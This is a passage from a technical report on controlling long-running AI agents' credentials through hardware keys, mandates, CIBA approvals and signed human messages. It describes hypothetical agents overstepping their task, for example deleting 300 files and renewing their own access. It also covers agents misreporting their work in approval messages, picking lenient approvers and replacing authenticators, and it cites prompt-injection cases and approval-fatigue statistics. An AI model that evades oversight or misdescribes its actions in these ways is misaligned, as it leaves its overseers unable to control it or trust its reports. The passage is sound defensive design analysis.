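According to the draft, DBSC won't stop an attacker who is on the device, because any program running as the user can probably still get signatures. DBSC also gives the site no guarantee about which device holds the key or what state that device is in. Malware present at login can therefore register its own key, which needn't be in hardware.

Logging in to a site through an account with another provider creates a similar opening, because the provider often doesn't ask for a password again if the user is already signed in. Malware can then start a new session with a key that it can copy off the device. Under W3C's remedy, the site receiving the login accepts only the key already registered with the provider.

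*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) states that the aim is to force malware to act on the victim's own device, where it is easier to detect. That restriction does not contain an AI agent that is meant to run on the device. If an agent operates the engineer's browser, the browser refreshes the cookies for the agent just as it does for her.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a hardware-key scheme for AI agents. The scheme starts from passkeys, key pairs that a person's phone or computer creates for individual websites. A person has to approve each use of a passkey, for example with a touch, which an autonomous agent can't do. In the proposal, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and decides when to sign. The agent can request a signature but never has the keys.

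Before the coding agent starts, the authenticator creates a key that works only at the repository service. It sends the service the public key with evidence of what protects the private key. The engineer reads a draft mandate in plain language and signs it with her passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need her fresh approval, the weakest key protection she accepts, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. For example, it might allow writes to one repository, require approval for each deployment, and expire at 18:30.

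When the agent tries to log in to the repository, the authenticator checks that the mandate allows this service and action, that it hasn't expired, and that the key still has the protection the mandate requires. If so, it signs a message containing the action, a challenge from the service and a counter that rises with each use. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a planted instruction can't make the agent log in to an attacker's site with the repository key.

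The service repeats these checks itself. If the counter hasn't risen, it treats the key as cloned and revokes the credential. Otherwise it issues a short-lived access token that the agent can use only with DPoP proofs.

This arrangement could shorten the residual window because each call needs a new proof that only the authenticator can sign. Suppose an administrator revokes the agent's credential at 13:02 and the revocation message reaches the authenticator within a second. The authenticator destroys the key, and the agent can no longer use its token, even though the token doesn't expire until 13:15. If the message reaches only the repository service, the service refuses the next token and the agent stops by 13:15. If it reaches neither, the agent can continue until the mandate expires at 18:30.

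The authenticator also has to attest again during the credential's life, and a failed check revokes the credential. Ganesan defines four levels of key protection so that services don't have to interpret every manufacturer's evidence. At the lowest level, the key is kept in software. A TPM or Secure Enclave reaches the second-highest level, and the highest requires a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code.

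If the agent delegates, the sub-agent gets a child mandate. Its services, actions and expiry must fall within the parent's, and it can't allow weaker key protection than the parent does. A chain of delegations therefore can't extend the mandate past 18:30. OAuth's token exchange leaves this rule to each company.

#### What exists so far

The proposal builds on working technologies, including passkeys, TPMs and DPoP, but Ganesan hasn't built a full authenticator or reported any speed or usability figures. The argument for the design's security is informal.

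The paper compares the design with five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and limited the damage in two. One of the three is the 2025 attack on Nx, a software development tool, in which malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That conclusion is plausible, because the packages could not have read keys held in hardware, but it assumes that every service the developers used accepted hardware-bound keys. For services that don't, the authenticator would obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the agent.

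Speed could be an obstacle because the authenticator would have to make a signature and write a log record for each of the coding agent's 216,000 calls.

### The five cases

| Case | Hardware key that the agent can call directly | Agent Authenticator, as designed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Someone copies the token elsewhere | The copy fails if every call needs a proof. A DBSC cookie works until it expires. | The copy fails |
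| (b) An attacker controls the host | The attacker can get signatures while there, but can't take the key | The authenticator signs only for programs it launched, but an administrator can defeat this check |
| (c) The agent acts outside its task | The hardware signs its requests | The authenticator refuses actions outside the mandate and signs harmful ones within it |
| (d) The agent runs on after its task has stopped | It keeps renewing | It continues until someone revokes the credential or the mandate expires |
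| (e) An intruder controls the issuer | The intruder can issue tokens for a key of their own | The same, and Ganesan excludes a compromised identity provider from the analysis |

A hardware key makes an attack on the host easier to end. Once the company removes an intruder from the coding agent's machine, the intruder can no longer sign with the key. An intruder who had copied a key from a file could keep signing elsewhere until someone revoked it.

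The authenticator identifies a program by which process started it, which leaves a gap that matters particularly for coding agents. These agents install packages, and a package's installation script runs as a child process of the agent. The authenticator may therefore sign for a malicious script because the script appears to belong to the agent's family of processes, though the mandate still limits what the script can do.

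When an agent strays from its task, the mandate's scope limits what it can do, and the hardware adds little. The authenticator signs all 300 deletions at 12:50 because they are writes to the permitted repository. It rejects writes to another team's repository, but a service could enforce the same limit with an ordinary, narrowly scoped token.

### When a device key is an outside root

If the coding agent runs under the engineer's user account and can call the TPM, it can get a signature whenever it needs one, so it can renew its own credentials even though it can't copy the key.

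The key can be part of an outside root if something the agent can't influence decides whether the hardware signs. An authenticator meets that condition if it runs under a separate account and follows a mandate that the agent can't edit. Requiring a person to be present could also meet it. Ganesan cites a draft standard under which a TPM key works only while a verified user is at the device.

An agent with administrator rights can defeat this arrangement by replacing the authenticator, and many developers grant those rights so that their agents can install software. Changing the computer's clock would help the agent less, because the service checks the mandate's expiry against its own clock.

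An engineer can test her setup from the agent's account. She can call the hardware directly, request a signature under an expired mandate, and request one for a repository outside the mandate. All three attempts should fail.

She can also switch off her laptop, a crude control that needs no network. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that hardware protects bound tokens while the client is offline, because an attacker can't reach the key. If she switches the laptop off at 13:02, neither the agent nor an intruder can sign anything new, although jobs already in a queue may still run.

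### Lost devices

A key that never leaves its hardware can't be backed up, so if the engineer's laptop fails at 15:00, the coding agent can't continue on another machine with the same credential. Under DPoP, a public client's refresh token is tied to the lost key, so the agent needs a new approval. A confidential client authenticates to the issuer separately, so its refresh token still works after the DPoP key changes.

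If a laptop is stolen while running and unlocked, the thief can use the agent's key until somebody revokes it. The Agent Authenticator registers a separate credential for each agent at each service, so an administrator can revoke the laptop's credentials without affecting agents elsewhere. Any credential the administrator misses stops working when the mandate expires.

The procedure for registering a replacement key needs as much protection as the original key. With DBSC, a user who loses a device logs in again, so a thief who has the password and passes any other login checks can register a device too. If the coding agent could register a new key by itself, it could replace a revoked one within seconds. Registration must therefore require someone else's approval, such as the engineer's signature on a new mandate.

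### Agents on rented cloud machines

Many agents run on cloud machines that exist only for one task. The hardware belongs to the provider, which may move the work or start 20 copies of it. Copying the machine's disk also copies any key stored on it. Keeping the key in the provider's hardware prevents this, but that key disappears when the task ends.

Ganesan's cloud version uses the same protocol with a different authenticator, which runs beside the agent or as a key service in a trusted execution environment. The authenticator releases keys only after the machine proves that it is running the expected software, and each credential lasts for one task. If the engineer moves the coding agent from her laptop to the cloud at 15:00, the laptop's key stays on the laptop, and the cloud copy gets a new key and a child mandate that still expires by 18:30.

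The strongest protection requires a machine with a trusted execution environment. An ordinary cloud machine that relies on its platform identity gets only the level of protection just above software keys. Renewal on such a machine depends mainly on attestation of the running code, with the limits already described.

The engineer's passkey stays on her own phone or laptop, outside the cloud machine. When the agent requests a deployment, the authenticator can send her a summary of that one action, and she signs her approval on her own device. An intruder who controls the cloud machine can request a deployment but can't produce her signature.

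## Renewal approved by a person

Neither attestation nor a hardware key would have stopped the coding agent's renewal at 12:52:30, when it was already deleting files. An engineer looking at the repository could have seen the damage, so an issuer might require a person to approve each renewal. The approval is outside the agent's control as long as the agent can't answer in the person's place, but people get tired and aren't always at work.

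### Signing in again and stepping up

The simplest method is to make the person sign in again at fixed intervals. *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63B-4) from NIST, the US standards agency, limits how long a login session can last at three levels of security.

| Level | Longest session before signing in again | Longest inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | No limit required |
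| 2 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Only the 12-hour limit is mandatory, and the other figures are recommendations. The previous edition, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, was stricter at level 2, with mandatory limits of 12 hours and 30 minutes.

These limits would hardly affect the coding agent. Even at level 3, the engineer could sign in at noon and the agent would finish its six-hour task before she had to sign in again. If she left her desk, the inactivity limit would end her own session but not necessarily the agent's token. NIST's *Session Management* explains that signing in again confirms that the user hasn't walked away without logging out. It forbids services from treating an access token as a sign that the user is present, because access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after the user has left. The engineer's sign-in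 limits the agent only if the issuer refuses renewal when that sign-in is too old.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) describes a method that lets a service apply a similar rule to individual requests. Suppose the deployment service requires the engineer to have signed in within the past 30 minutes. At 16:00 the agent requests a deployment with a token showing that she signed in at noon. The service refuses and returns an error that includes the maximum sign-in age, 1,800 seconds. The agent then sends her browser to the issuer, she signs in again, and the agent repeats its request with a new token showing the new sign-in time. A service can also require a stronger sign-in method.

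The sign-in time is good evidence because it doesn't change when the agent renews its token. But it doesn't show that the person knew about the deployment, and the method requires them to be at a browser.

### One approval, from request to token

The CIBA standard lets a person approve access while away from her desk. A program asks the issuer for access, and the issuer asks the user on a separate device, often a phone (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends CIBA for long-running agents, partly because an agent can continue with other work while it waits for the user's answer.

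Suppose the issuer renews the coding agent's token automatically until 15:00 and then requires the engineer's approval for the rest of the task. At 15:00 the agent proves its identity to the issuer, states what access it wants and names the engineer as the approver. It can add a short text for her to read, called a binding message. The issuer replies at once with a request number and a time limit, which is 120 seconds in Fernandez and colleagues' example. The agent's current token lasts until 15:07:30, so a limit of seven and a half minutes would give her the most time to respond without interrupting the work.

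The issuer then contacts her phone. She unlocks it, proves who she is, and sees which agent sent the request, what access it requested and the message. Using a separate device matters because an agent running under her account on her laptop might be able to click an approval button there.

While the approver decides, the agent checks for an answer every few seconds or waits for the issuer to notify it. If she refuses or the time runs out, the agent gets an error. If she approves at 15:03, the issuer signs a token that allows writes to the repository until 15:18.

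CIBA doesn't require the approver's phone to sign the text she read. The agent can sign its request and the issuer signs the result, so proof of what she approved depends on the issuer's records. The mandate in the Agent Authenticator proposal would be better evidence because she would sign it with her own passkey.

When a person approves a renewal, the issuer may return a refresh token along with the new access token. If the refresh token alone is enough for later renewals, its holder can keep renewing without another approval. The issuer should therefore withhold the refresh token or allow no renewals past the end of the period the person approved.

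### Approving a renewal and approving an action

Suppose the issuer requires the engineer's approval every 15 minutes. Counting the first approval at noon, she answers 24 requests in six hours. Each is from the same agent for the same access to the same repository. At each renewal, the agent has made 9,000 calls since her last answer, but the request includes no information about them. Her approval allows up to 9,000 more calls that the agent hasn't chosen yet. If the agent behaves well, she should approve all 24 requests, and she will soon know her answer before reading them.

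Approving a specific action gives the approver something definite to judge. If the request is to deploy one build, she can look at the changes and the test results before she answers. Her approval should produce a single-use token for that build, and the deployment service should check the approval again just before the release goes live.

She can't approve every action this way, because the task involves 216,000 calls. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget. One instruction to get more clicks could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds, as the agent pauses campaigns, changes bids and moves money. Asking a person to approve each call would cause what South calls consent fatigue, in which people approve requests by reflex.

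### How well people judge repeated requests

The best recent figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93 percent of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97 percent.

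A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic says most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a vendor's blog that relays Anthropic's data, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and did as well late in a session as at the start.

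The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, though the later commands may also have been harder to judge. The 17 percent is at least as worrying, because these reviewers had seen few requests and still missed about five in six dangerous commands, which rest breaks wouldn't fix. The reviewers may have had too little information, and a request to renew a token contains even less than a request to run a named command.

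Anthropic has an interest in these results because it makes the classifier, and customers use its agent more when they don't have to approve each step. A fair comparison also has to count safe commands blocked by mistake, because a filter that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

If the engineer refused 5 percent of harmful renewals, a misbehaving agent with 15-minute tokens would keep its access for an average of five hours, by the T/p calculation. The actual time could be longer, because someone who has approved the same request ten times is likely to approve it again.

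An attacker can also keep sending requests until the user tires and approves one. If the user wrongly approves 2 percent of requests, an attacker who can send 24 has a 38 percent chance of success, and one who can send 100 has an 87 percent chance. CIBA lets an issuer require a secret user code before it contacts the phone. But the program must ask the user for the code every time and may not store it, so an agent can't use this option while its owner is away. For agents, a better rule is to block further requests after one refusal until the owner restarts the task. Bertocci and Campbell warn of a similar problem with step-up, where a malicious service could keep triggering sign-in requests.

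### Who writes the request

In CIBA, the program that wants access supplies the binding message. Its original purpose is to show a code such as "W4SCT" on both devices so that the user can tell that the request on her phone belongs to the transaction in front of her. ConnectID (2026) requires the message in its version of CIBA and uses it to state the purpose of the request. South suggests that agents use it to give people detailed context.

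If the person approving a renewal relies on the agent's message, an agent that has gone wrong gets to describe its own conduct. A coding agent that has deleted 300 files could ask for more time with the message "Removing unused files, all tests pass." This could be an honest mistake, if a planted instruction told the agent that the files were unused. Signing the request doesn't help, because the signature shows only that the agent wrote the message, not that the message is true.

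The description that the approver reads has to come from a component that the agent can't influence. The issuer can list the exact access it will grant and how long that access will last. The repository's server can count changed and deleted files, and the test system can report the test results. The agent's explanation can appear below these facts, labelled as the agent's. A language model that summarises the agent's work isn't a safe substitute for these sources, because it may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

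South describes a related feature of the Model Context Protocol, in which a tool's server sends the user to a trusted web page for a sensitive decision. The user's input there never passes through the agent's software. The text on the page must still come from a reliable source, because a trusted page can display a false description that the agent supplied.

An engineer can test her company's system by having an agent request access to one repository while its message names another. Her phone should show the repository the token would cover.

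### Asking less often

**Approval at the end of each stage.** The engineer could approve the agent's plan at noon, review the finished code at 16:00 and approve the deployment at 17:30. She would make three decisions instead of 24, each about something she can examine. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. The figure shows that users don't approve plans by reflex, but not that they notice dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan only because they want a different approach.

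The drawback is that the agent can make 144,000 calls between noon and 16:00 without asking her, so the issuer's automatic checks must still run at least every 15 minutes. Each stage also needs a time limit, because an agent that decides when a stage is over could avoid review by never finishing it.

**A longer mandate with narrow scope.** South proposes that people set limits in advance, such as a budget, the data an agent may read or how fast it may make calls. The issuer and services then enforce those limits. In a variant, the user approves an aim in plain language, such as booking travel to a conference, and the system works out the permissions, possibly with an AI model's help. She should see those permissions before she approves, because the model may have misunderstood her. For the coding agent, they might allow writes to one repository until 18:30 but no deployment. This needs no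 further approvals, but it also means she isn't consulted if the agent damages that repository.

A renewal request can summarize what has changed since the last approval. One that reads "300 files deleted since your last approval, 4 in the three hours before" gives the approver a reason to refuse. South also suggests that systems approve routine actions automatically and use CIBA only for unusual ones, which would keep requests rare enough to be surprising. But the approver then sees only what the automatic check finds suspicious. South reports no measurements for any of these ideas. A company could measure their effect by occasionally sending a renewal request with alarming figures for a harmless task and counting how many people refuse.

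**Refusal when nobody answers.** If silence counted as approval, a misbehaving agent could wait until its owner was asleep. CIBA prevents this because a request that expires produces no token. Requiring an answer causes more interruptions, but this is less of a problem when approval is requested less often. If the engineer answers 95 percent of requests in time, the task has a 69 percent chance of being interrupted with 23 requests after the one at noon, but only about a 10 percent chance with two.

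### Authority from the last human message

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the latest message from a verified person. The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for and checks every tool call the agent sends through it. When the engineer writes to the agent, her software uses her secret key to sign the message, her name, the session, the time and a single-use number. The gateway verifies the signature and makes this the session's active message for a limited time. The agent must cite that message in every call, and the gateway checks each call against the rules for the engineer's role, such as limits on which files and web addresses the call may involve.

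The agent can't extend this authority by itself, as long as it can't read the machine that holds her key. But a six-hour task brings back the earlier choice between frequent approvals and long-lived authority. If each message stays active for 15 minutes, she has to write 24 of them, and typing "carry on" will soon be as automatic as pressing a button. A single message that stays active for six hours would cover the whole task.

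Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks, running each attack five times, and counted a failure if the model attempted the dangerous call even once. The 14 models that completed the set refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala acknowledges that the blocking result follows from the setup, because the policy denied those tools to everyone except the owner and the test treated the caller as someone else.

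In a comparison on nine reconstructed incidents, the full gateway, which uses signed messages, blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use, so blocking the call required checking who sent the request.

The signed messages don't help when an attack reaches the agent during the real user's session. On a banking benchmark, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so using a list of known payees, which also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. If the coding agent reads a planted instruction in a bug report, it acts under the engineer's own message and can delete any file she is allowed to delete. The gateway also has no effect on tools that bypass it. When Kodathala left an agent program's built-in tools switched on,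 the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The tests had no human approvers, so they provide no evidence about approval fatigue.

### The five cases

Human approval works best when the owner has stopped the task but the agent keeps running. An engineer who cancelled a job at 14:00 and gets a renewal request from it at 14:15 has an obvious reason to refuse, and the credential also expires if she ignores the request. But if she approved a longer mandate, the agent may not ask her again for hours, so the issuer also needs to check the task tracker.

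A thief who has copied the token can't renew it without triggering an approval request on the engineer's phone, but that request may look just like the agent's. Two requests for the same period would be a warning sign, and the issuer should detect them itself instead of relying on her to notice.

An attacker who controls the agent's host can request renewal in the agent's name when the approver expects a request. If she approves requests on her phone, the attacker can't approve one for her but can use whatever access she grants. If her approval covers only one named build, the attacker can deploy only that build.

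When the agent itself strays from its task (c), whether the approver refuses renewal depends on what she sees. She might refuse if she sees a count of deleted files reported by the repository's server, but probably not if she sees only the agent's own message. She will usually miss harm that looks like ordinary work.

The last case (e) includes the approver herself. Someone could steal her unlocked phone, deceive her or pressure her. A company can require two people to approve a deployment, although two people who both press yes by habit add little protection. An intruder at the issuer doesn't need her approval. Neither does an intruder at Kodathala's gateway, who could forge her messages because the gateway holds a copy of each user's signing key.

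### Absent approvers and work at night

Many people want agents so that they can leave them to work unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. If a person had to approve a credential renewal every 15 minutes, that run would have produced 28 requests.

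That agent left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they take effect. This suggests a sensible mandate for night work, in which the agent may write to its own copy of the code and propose changes but can't merge them into the main version or deploy them. The engineer makes those decisions in the morning, and the mandate expires soon after she is due back.

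If an agent needs a decision sooner, a colleague on duty can make it. The colleague knows less about the task and may approve to avoid delaying someone else's work, so she needs the same independent description and clear permission to refuse. The issuer also has to choose who gets the request. In CIBA, the program identifies the person to ask, and an agent free to choose could pick whoever approves most readily.

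If no colleague is on duty to approve the renewal, the agent has to stop. If it needs approval at 1 a.m. and the engineer returns at 8, the issuer could keep the request open while the agent saves its work and lets its token expire. When the engineer opens the request, the issuer should generate a new description, because other people may have changed the repository overnight.
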